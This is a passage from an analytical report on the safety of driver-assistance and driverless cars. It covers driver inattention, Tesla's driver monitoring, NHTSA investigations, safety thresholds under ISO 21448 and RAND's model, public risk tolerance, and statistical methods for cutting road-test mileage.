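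IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) is an earlier account of the ten Volvo drivers in group A, so its results are not separate confirmation. After a correction to the data, it reports that they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. They showed no such lapse with adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering. They were distracted 7.6% of the time with it at first and 9.8% later, less than when they drove manually. Having to steer may keep drivers' attention on the road.

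The illustration assumes that better software makes drivers less attentive. Volvo's first update comes closest to testing this, because it kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to drop out. Group B, which drove after that update, was slightly more distracted with Pilot Assist than group A in both halves of the month. This fits the assumption, but Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software had caused any of the differences between groups.

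These studies also did not measure *m*. They recorded what drivers did with their eyes and hands, and a driver eating a sandwich may still brake in time. Estimating *m* requires counting the failures that drivers caught as well as those they missed. Tesla may have enough data to attempt this, but outsiders do not. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla blacks out the description of what happened in 99.9% of the driver-assistance crash reports it files with the US government.

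The evidence suggests that many people pay less attention when the car steers, and that some of them start to do so quickly. Nobody outside the companies knows whether *m* rises fast enough to cancel out an improvement in the software.

### Driver monitoring

Carmakers use driver monitoring to keep *m* low. The older method senses force on the steering wheel, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to attention. Bainbridge described the same mistake in factories, where managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

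Since 2024 Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla's manual says that this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Owners have reportedly fooled it with dolls' heads. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 kilometres per hour on a Canadian highway with two children in the car.

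On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If his account is correct, neither the software nor the driver-monitoring camera prevented the crash, although the closure was marked with cones, flares and flashing lights.

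Even a camera that works perfectly can only detect where the driver is looking. It should catch most drivers who are texting, which is a large benefit, but it can't catch one who watches the road while thinking about something else. The company also has to want to catch distracted drivers. When Musk was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," although texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

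Version 15 of FSD improves driver monitoring in one way and loosens it in another. According to the release notes that Teslarati reproduced, the camera now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which partly fixes a known weakness. The notes also list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" as an improvement. These profiles make the car drive faster, which generally leaves less time to react.

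Relaxing the monitoring could be reasonable if the software has improved enough. If Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement in critical interventions holds on ordinary roads, *m* could rise up to 25-fold in those profiles before uncorrected failures became more frequent. If the improvement is twofold, *m* can no more than double. The release notes give no figures for driver attentiveness before the change or for what Tesla expects afterwards.

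### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The largest body of evidence on failures that supervising drivers missed comes from NHTSA. In August 2021 the agency began to investigate why Teslas on Autopilot were hitting stopped emergency vehicles, starting with 11 crashes. According to NHTSA, in the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven collisions with detailed data, the car had detected hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before the crash. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency took this to mean that drivers could comply with Tesla's hands-on-wheel rule without paying attention.

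NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the final results. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

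| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. One of the crashes NHTSA investigated was a fatal collision in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. Investigators inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

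These figures show that inattention was behind many of the crashes, but they aren't enough to calculate *m*, because investigators looked only at crashes and not at the failures that drivers caught. The 211 frontal crashes would imply an *m* of 10% if Autopilot had mishandled about 2,100 such hazards, and 0.1% if it had mishandled 211,000.

NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a "weak driver engagement system" with software that would operate in many situations. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, which discourages people from taking part in the driving. Rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name Autopilot invited too much trust.

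In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the vehicles it had sold in the US, because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks and let the car suspend Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

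It is less clear that the fix worked. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into the recall, after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. NHTSA also said that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily switch it off. A Digital Trends timeline published in October 2026 lists no result for the second investigation.

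### Full Self-Driving under investigation

Watching the road helps only if the driver can tell that the car is about to fail and has time to intervene. NHTSA has two open investigations into FSD, each dealing with one of these conditions.

The older investigation, from October 2024, concerns glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras alone and is meant to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review it gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. The agency has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of them.

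In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation to find out whether a defect might exist, and upgrades it when it has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real. An upgrade typically comes before a potential recall but does not guarantee one. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. It also asked Tesla, which began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

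NHTSA's newer investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers 2.88 million cars and started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports describe cars driving through red lights or entering oncoming lanes. The agency wants to know whether some manoeuvres happen so suddenly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". For such failures, *m* could be close to 100% even with an alert driver, and better monitoring would not help.

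By December 2025, owner complaints had risen to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time, and to provide a timeline beginning 30 seconds before the violation. Tesla's answers would be the closest thing yet to official data on *m*. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time, partly because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). The review was still under way in October 2026, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

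### Why a demonstration has an unusually good supervisor

NHTSA lists six crashes in which a Tesla on FSD went through a red light and hit other vehicles. In at least some incidents, the car had first come to a complete stop. Musk's car also set off from a red light during his live drive in 2023, but he braked in time. He knew he was testing an unfinished build, and he had been at the wheel for only 20 minutes, well under the limit of about half an hour that Bainbridge gives for staying attentive while little happens.

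A customer who has used the system for 100 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour has driven 3,000 miles. If the system has one critical failure per 100 miles, the customer will have seen about 30 and will know what to watch for. If it has one per 10,000 miles, there is a 74% chance that the customer has never seen one.

A clean safety record from expert supervisors can therefore hide a serious problem. Tesla's engineers in Europe supervised more than 793,000 test miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. If the software had a critical failure every 1,000 miles and the engineers missed one in 1,000 of those failures, they would still have had a 45% chance of recording no collisions. Customers who missed one in 50 would have about 16 collisions over the same distance with the same software.

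The remedy is to count all critical failures, including those that test drivers caught. If a company publishes that count, outsiders can estimate the software's failure rate and then apply a realistic *m* for customers. Collision counts alone show only how well the software works with an expert supervising it.

### Taking the driver away

A driverless car has an *m* of 100% for any failure that a driver would have had to catch, so the system alone has to meet the target. The larger the share of failures the driver was catching, the more the system must improve. To stay as safe as it was with its nervous driver, the first system in the illustration would have to become 1,000 times more reliable. The second would have to become 50 times more reliable to match its safety with its relaxed driver. Even a 25-fold gain, as large as the one Tesla claims for version 15, would leave the second system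 twice as dangerous as it was with that driver, because it would fail once per 25,000 miles with nobody to catch the failure.

To reach one failure per 300,000 miles, the second system needs about 2.5 more nines of reliability. If Karpathy's recollection of two or three nines in five years is a fair guide, the improvement would take four to six years. Good results from supervised miles are therefore little help in predicting when a company can remove the driver, unless the company also reports what its drivers had to do.

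Removing the driver eliminates some mistakes, such as pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds later. An operator can reduce the failure rate further by keeping its cars on roads and in weather that the software handles well. This is harder with customers' cars, which are sold to go anywhere.

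Remote staff can help a car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed, but they can hardly replace a driver who brakes when the car turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge advised that the machine must respond reliably by itself, however much that costs. If it can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised engineers not to build it.

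## How safe a system should be before release

The average American vehicle crashes about once per 300,000 miles. Matching that record is an obvious target for a car with no driver, but it is among the most lenient. A regulator could instead require the record of a sober, attentive driver, a fifth of the human death rate, or practically no incidents at all. For a fleet of 1.7 million cars, the strictest of these targets is more than 2,000 times as demanding as the average driver's record.

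### Acceptance principles in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 tells developers to decide how much residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is acceptable. It doesn't set a figure, but Betschinske and colleagues list four principles from the standard for choosing one.

A positive risk balance means the system causes fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers would. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compares the system with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. That is a harder target than the average car on the road, because many older cars cannot brake automatically for an obstacle. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the principle draws on a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations.

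"Globalement au moins aussi bon" (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. GAME, which replaces "aussi bon" with "équivalent", means much the same. How safe the new system must be depends on which existing system is the reference. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. A regulator that used Waymo as the reference would have to refuse a rival whose cars crash half as often as people, even though replacing human drivers with those cars would prevent crashes.

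Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new technology must not noticeably raise the death rate of the healthiest age group, older children, of whom about two in 10,000 die each year. Railway engineers usually take this to mean that any one technology may cause at most one death per 100,000 people a year. Between 11 and 12 people per 100,000 die on American roads each year, so if driverless cars did all the driving, they would have to be nearly 12 times as safe as human drivers.

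"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth, but it sets no fixed failure rate. Suppose an extra sensor costs $200 per car, or $340 million for 1.7 million cars. If it prevents 100 deaths over the cars' lifetime, that is $3.4 million per death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the company should fit the sensor. If it prevents only one death, the company can reasonably leave it out. A car that is safer than any human driver can therefore fail this test if its maker skipped a cheap improvement. To know when to stop, the developer must also estimate the remaining risk. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that data on human drivers may be a poor guide to that risk, because automated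 cars behave differently.

Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative, "effectively no fleet incidents". If this means less than one expected death across the fleet in ten years, the standard becomes stricter as the fleet grows. Tesla's roughly 1,700 robotaxis in Austin and Dallas, each driving 150 miles a day, would have to be about 11 times as safe as human drivers. A fleet as large as Tesla's customer base, with each car driving 30 miles a day, would have to be 2,200 times as safe as human drivers.

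The table applies the thresholds to US rates for 2024. The last column is for 1.7 million driverless cars. The death figures are calculated on the assumption that deaths fall in proportion to crashes.

| Threshold | Police-reported crashes per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 188 | 1.19 | 220 |
| 10% safer | 169 | 1.07 | 200 |
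| Sober, attentive driver (33% safer) | 125 | 0.79 | 150 |
| As good as Waymo (68% safer) | 60 | 0.38 | 71 |
| Five times as safe | 38 | 0.24 | 44 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 16 | 0.10 | 19 |
| 100 times as safe | 1.9 | 0.012 | 2 |
| Less than one death expected in ten years | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

### Which human driver

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who were drunk, asleep or texting. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a car matching this average would crash more often than sober drivers do, but less often than drunk drivers.

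Goodall estimated how often a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious crashes, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. Model driving made up about 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. The model driver had 13.5 crashes per million miles, about a third below the average of 20.2. Both rates include bumps that did no damage.

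Almost all of that gain came from paying attention. Removing distracted driving alone cut the crash rate by 33%, while removing drunk driving alone cut it by only 0.5%, presumably because few of the recorded drivers were drunk and most of the crashes were minor. Drunk driving causes a far larger share of deaths than of minor crashes, so the model driver's death rate is probably more than 33% lower, which would make the table's 0.79 too lenient.

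A model driver who switched to a car that is 20% safer than the average driver would have 20% more crashes than when driving by hand. Drivers with a child in the back seat did even better than model drivers, with a third of the average crash rate, though parents may also choose safer times and roads.

Waymo also compares its cars with a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watching the road, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. The same crash can be judged differently under these two standards. Early in 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, as Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) recounts. Comparing the car with an attentive driver is a good way to judge how quickly it braked. A careful driver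 might also have slowed down beforehand, because it was school drop-off time and cars were double-parked. Koopman's standard seems better for such places, but it is harder to quantify.

Some robotaxi passengers would not otherwise have travelled by car. In Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017, cars had 0.28 occupant deaths per 100 million passenger miles and buses had 0.015. A robotaxi would therefore have to be about 95% safer than an ordinary car for a bus passenger to switch to it without taking on more risk.

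### RAND's case for early release

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known case for a low threshold. It compares selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The core of the calculation is simple:

lives saved in a year = road deaths without driverless cars × their share of all miles × how much safer they are

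Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users must supply the model's assumptions about how conditions change over time, because the model does not predict them itself. Users set the growth in travel, the pace of adoption, the safety of ordinary cars, and the safety of driverless cars at first and later. They also choose how much driverless cars change the amount people travel and whether older driverless cars can be upgraded.

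Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing two policies, releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver or waiting until they are safer still. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. It saved thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

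In an example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40 but save only 580,000 lives.

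A simplified version of this example shows which assumptions matter. In it, 40,000 people a year would die without driverless cars, and adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's dates. Early release again saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting until 2040, though the totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that travel grows.

| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
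|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, 90% safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, 90% safer by 2040 | 820,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% *more dangerous*, 90% safer by 2035 | 830,000 |
| Release in 2025 at 90% safer | 860,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Release in 2020, followed almost at once by a ban until 2045 | 300,000 |

RAND stresses that self-driving cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. That effect is small in this example, because five more years of slow improvement lead to only about 20,000 more deaths. Nearly all the benefit of early release comes from starting the slow replacement of human-driven cars 20 years sooner.

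The length of the wait matters much more. If developers could make cars 90% safer within five years without selling any, waiting would save slightly more lives than early release, because people would adopt the better cars faster. RAND considers such rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Waymo's history partly supports that view, since the project began in 2009 and took far longer than five years. But Waymo reached 68% fewer crashes with a small fleet and without selling any cars. A recent recall of its fleet covered just over 3,000 vehicles, according to NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies. Tesla instead collects data from customers by releasing a system that they supervise, rather than a driverless car.

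Adoption may not follow RAND's pattern either. Tesla can send software to cars it has already sold, so if the cars' hardware is good enough, waiting a year for better software may not delay adoption by a full year.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). That is a fair criticism of the totals, but most changes to the inputs don't change the direction of the result. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report.

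### The case for a stricter bar

A threshold of 10% safer is useful only if someone can tell when a car meets it. By the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier report, showing 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, or nearly three years of driving by 1.7 million cars. RAND admitted that there was no accepted way to judge whether a car was safer than a human driver. A regulator that approves every system that looks 10% safer will therefore approve some that are less safe than human drivers.

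In the simplified example, such a mistake causes few deaths, because hardly anyone owns a driverless car in the early years. But if Tesla made 1.7 million cars driverless overnight with an update, and the software was twice as deadly as human drivers, the cars would kill about 220 more people a year than their owners would have. Requiring a system to halve deaths leaves a margin for error, and can be checked in about 1.1 billion miles instead of 51 billion.

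A bad crash could also turn the public against all driverless cars. Kalra herself thought a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, so she put the right threshold "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the simplified example, early release is still better than waiting until 2040 unless a ban until 2045 is more than about 75% likely. A regulator could instead wait three years, until the cars are 26% safer. About 75,000 more people would die than with early release, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of such a ban by at least 14 percentage points.

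The evidence on backlash is mixed. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that Cruise paid a settlement of about $10 million, that California fined it for being less than truthful about the crash, and that General Motors closed it in December 2024. Waymo continued to grow, however, so a serious crash has so far been able to destroy a company, particularly one that misled its regulator, but not the whole industry.

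Another argument concerns consent. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who says a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is only partly convincing, because regulators approve drugs that kill some patients if they save many more. But patients in a trial have agreed to take part, unlike a pedestrian who shares the road with an experimental car.

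### What the public demands

Surveys suggest that most people want far more than a 10% improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people which of a range of traffic risks they would accept. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept both, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe, a level the researchers call "tolerable". Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's, which the researchers call "broadly acceptable". Goodall notes that the survey, held in Tianjin, China, gave American crash and death rates that were only about a quarter of the real ones.

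Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea (*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*). The ratio between the risk people accepted from human-driven cars and from self-driving cars was 5.5 for deaths, compared with 4.7 in China. It was lower for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and for property damage (3.5 in both countries). But half of the Korean respondents would accept even *human-driven* cars only if they killed about an eighth as many people as they do now, and in China the figure was about a ninetieth. People in both countries ride in cars every day, so these answers exaggerate what they would refuse in practice. The ratio between the two kinds of car is more informative, since both groups faced the same kind of question.

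The same researchers then asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with the average safety of human drivers, either self-driving or driven by a person. The students found the self-driving taxi's risk less acceptable, and lower trust in the car explained the difference better than fear did.

Shariff and colleagues surveyed Americans and found two further reasons why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. In their first study, with 1,745 people, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars, which is logical, though most of them must have been wrong about their driving. Respondents also tended to demand more of a self-driving car than of a human driver at the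 higher safety levels, an example of what psychologists call algorithm aversion.

In another study, the researchers told half of 1,925 participants that most drivers overrate themselves. These participants placed themselves at about the 61st percentile for safety instead of the 73rd and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not fall significantly.

Shariff and colleagues suspect that promises of safety can make people react more harshly to a crash. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people wanted larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine that fails 2% of the time to one that fails 1% of the time but has a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People may feel the same betrayal when a driverless car sold as a safety device crashes.

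Survey answers like these are hard to turn into a rule for release. Goodall describes a survey by Nees in which most respondents wanted a self-driving car to be as safe as the top 1% to 5% of drivers. In the study behind Goodall's model driver, 3,546 people had 1,148 crashes, so at least two thirds had none, and a car could match the safest 5% only by never crashing. The survey questions were also hypothetical, and Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week show that many people will ride in a real self-driving car. Surveys of potential passengers are better for predicting demand than for setting a safety standard, because other road users, unlike passengers, cannot choose to avoid the car.

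### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 18 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians, roughly the US share, the system would cut those 100 deaths to 50, including 36 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 82 to 14. The system would have a positive risk balance, meaning fewer deaths overall, but it would make people in cars safer while putting pedestrians in more danger.

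This already happens with buses. Their passengers are far safer than people in cars, but by Goodall's figures buses kill 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million miles, twice as many as cars do. Part of the reason is that buses drive in crowded cities, and each one carries many passengers. Society accepts buses anyway, so a higher risk to pedestrians cannot always be a reason to refuse a vehicle. But safety figures should at least show that risk by reporting deaths inside and outside the car separately.

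Koopman and Widen's objection also covers careless behaviour by individual cars. One driver-assistance system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour because its maker had programmed it to, and NHTSA treated this as a safety defect. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, the public would still see a machine designed to break the law. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. In many of them the cars blocked fire crews without hitting anyone, so a crash rate would not count them. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

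Koopman and Widen therefore want a system to satisfy a list of constraints, not only to lower total risk. Other constraints could protect pedestrians, require obedience to traffic law or keep cars out of the way of fire engines. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls avoiding an increase in net harm "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement.

The obvious reply is that more people die whenever a constraint delays a safer system. Goodall gives the example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that car would spare the 100 pedestrians, but the 1,000 occupants would die. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* discusses strange errors, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. It argues for comparing how often driverless cars do something dangerous that a human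 wouldn't with how often the reverse happens, and for judging each company on its own record.

This reply is strong when regulators can only allow or refuse a release, but they usually have other options. They can make a company remove rolling stops, which has almost no downside, or keep its cars away from schools until the cars drive more safely around children. If a constraint would take years to satisfy and the net gain is large and well proven, the case for releasing the system anyway is much stronger, though someone still has to justify that choice to the people whose risk goes up.

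### The threshold for driver assistance

A driver-assistance feature, unlike a driverless car, leaves the same person at the wheel, so the fair comparison is between that person's driving with and without the feature on the same roads.

ISO 21448 applies this idea in its example of automatic emergency braking. The feature prevents rear-end collisions, but if it brakes for no reason, the car behind may run into it. Betschinske and colleagues explain that these false stops must be no more frequent than human drivers' rear-end collisions. If those collisions happen once per two million miles, the feature may make one false stop in that distance, or one per four million miles with a safety factor of two. The limit is strict because most false stops don't cause a crash, though it is also lenient because the feature cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

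The same reasoning gives a threshold for a system that also steers. Suppose a driver would crash once per 300,000 miles without the system, and the system prevents 30% of those crashes, which is one crash per million miles. The system does more good than harm only if the failures the driver misses cause fewer than one crash per million miles. If every missed failure causes a crash and the driver misses 1% of them, the system must average at least 10,000 miles between critical failures. If the driver misses 10%, it must average at least 100,000.

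A company can easily make this comparison too flattering. Owners of new cars may drive more carefully than the average person, and their cars already have emergency braking. If emergency braking alone prevents most of the crashes that the company credits to the whole system, automatic steering can prevent only the few that remain, and that benefit has to outweigh the risk it adds. The comparison should also count trips that people take only because they have the system. A tired driver who would otherwise have stopped at a motel may be safer driving with the system than without it, but less safe than if they had stopped.

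## Evidence that can stand in for hundreds of millions of test miles

If the reasoning in ISO 21448 leads to a limit of one false stop per four million miles for an emergency-braking feature, the developer has to show before release that the feature meets that limit. The standard includes a worked example of how many test miles this takes.

### From a benchmark to a test distance

The benchmark is the average distance people drive between rear-end collisions. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the developer calculates it by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Neither figure is exact, so the standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which gives the strictest limit.

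Under the zero-failure formula, the developer needs 12 million miles without a false stop to show with 95% confidence that the feature meets the limit. That would take 100 test cars 400 days at 300 miles a day each. If the feature brakes for no reason along the way, it has failed the test and the count starts again. Driving on until the failure rate looks better would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

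ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues say its example uses 67%, but the 4.6-fold increase they calculate for moving to 99% fits 63%. At 63%, four million miles would be enough, but a system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of passing.

### Splitting harm into four parts

So far the calculation treats every false stop as a collision, but most do nothing worse than annoy people. The standard therefore lets developers split harm into four parts. The car has to brake for no reason (the failure), another vehicle has to be close behind (exposure), its driver has to be unable to avoid a collision (uncontrollability), and the collision has to hurt someone (severity). As a formula:

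acceptable failure rate = acceptable rate of harm / (chance of exposure × chance that it is uncontrollable × chance that it is severe)

Suppose harm is acceptable at most once per 10 million miles and each of the three probabilities is 10%. Only one failure in 1,000 then causes harm, so a failure is acceptable once per 10,000 miles. The developer needs about 30,000 miles without a failure, which one test car can drive in 100 days, instead of 30 million miles without harm.

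The answer depends heavily on the three probabilities. If the software tends to brake for lorries in heavy traffic, a car might be close behind in 30% of false stops instead of 10%. The test should then be 90,000 miles long, and a system that only just met the 10,000-mile limit would cause three times the allowed harm. If all three probabilities are 20%, that system would cause eight times the allowed harm.

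Engineers may also have little data for each number. If the following driver fails to brake in time in two of 20 test-track trials, the estimated failure rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is 28%. Betschinske and colleagues note that the method does not account for this uncertainty.

In a Level 2 system that steers, the supervising driver has to control most failures, so the chance that a failure is uncontrollable is roughly *m*, the share of failures the driver misses. If a developer knows only that *m* lies between 0.1% and 10%, the required distance is uncertain by a factor of 100.

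The same approach shortens a test for deaths. Under the rule of three, it takes about 252 million miles without a death to show that a system's death rate is no higher than the 2024 rate. Human drivers have 157 police-reported crashes for every fatality, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would support the same claim, provided that the system's crashes are no deadlier than theirs. That assumption is risky because a car that nearly always brakes in time but occasionally fails to detect a trailer will have few crashes, many of them at full speed.

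Developers can also split the failure into steps. Before an emergency-braking system makes a false stop, it has to falsely predict a collision and then decide to act on that prediction. If it makes one false prediction per 1,000 miles, engineers can measure that rate quickly. But to meet the limit of one false stop per four million miles, it can act on at most one in 4,000 false predictions. Showing this takes 12,000 false predictions without a stop, or 12 million miles of driving, the same distance as testing without the split. The split helps only if developers can get the predictions without new test driving, such as from recordings made by older cars, and they would have to prove that those recordings are equivalent to new ones.

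### Ten ways to drive less

In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing road testing. They considered whether engineers can calculate how much road testing each method avoids, how robust its conclusions are, whether it is ready to use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They stress that the ratings are subjective.

| Approach | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Readiness | Works from outside |
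|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split harm into its preconditions | Good | Fair to good | Good | Good |
| Split the failure into steps | Good | Fair to good | Fair to good | Poor to good |
| Take credit for redundant components | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Accept lower confidence | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Sequential testing | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Good | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
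| Drive routes likely to provoke failures | Poor to good | Poor | Poor | Fair to good |
| Extreme value statistics | Good | Poor to good | Fair | Poor to good |
| Replay recorded drives | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Scenario tests | Fair to good | Fair | Fair | Poor to good |

Sequential testing works well because engineers can check the result as they go and continue after a failure instead of starting again. But it hardly reduces the miles needed when the system has no failures. To pass a flawless system in fewer miles than the ordinary test at 99% confidence, a sequential test would have to reject sufficiently safe systems about 92% of the time.

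Replaying recorded drives through new software is already common in the industry, and it would partly solve the problem that every software update makes earlier test miles weaker evidence. It works only while the hardware stays the same, because a new or repositioned camera would have recorded something different. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have captured, but the reviewers found no public details of how it works.

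The review concludes that no method can fully replace road testing, and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. This conclusion is more credible because Continental, the car-parts supplier that funded the review, would save money if its systems needed less road testing. But a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that Level 3 systems need only about as much road testing as Level 2 systems. Under ISO 21448's calculation they would need far more, so other evidence would have to make up the difference.

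### Scenario tests

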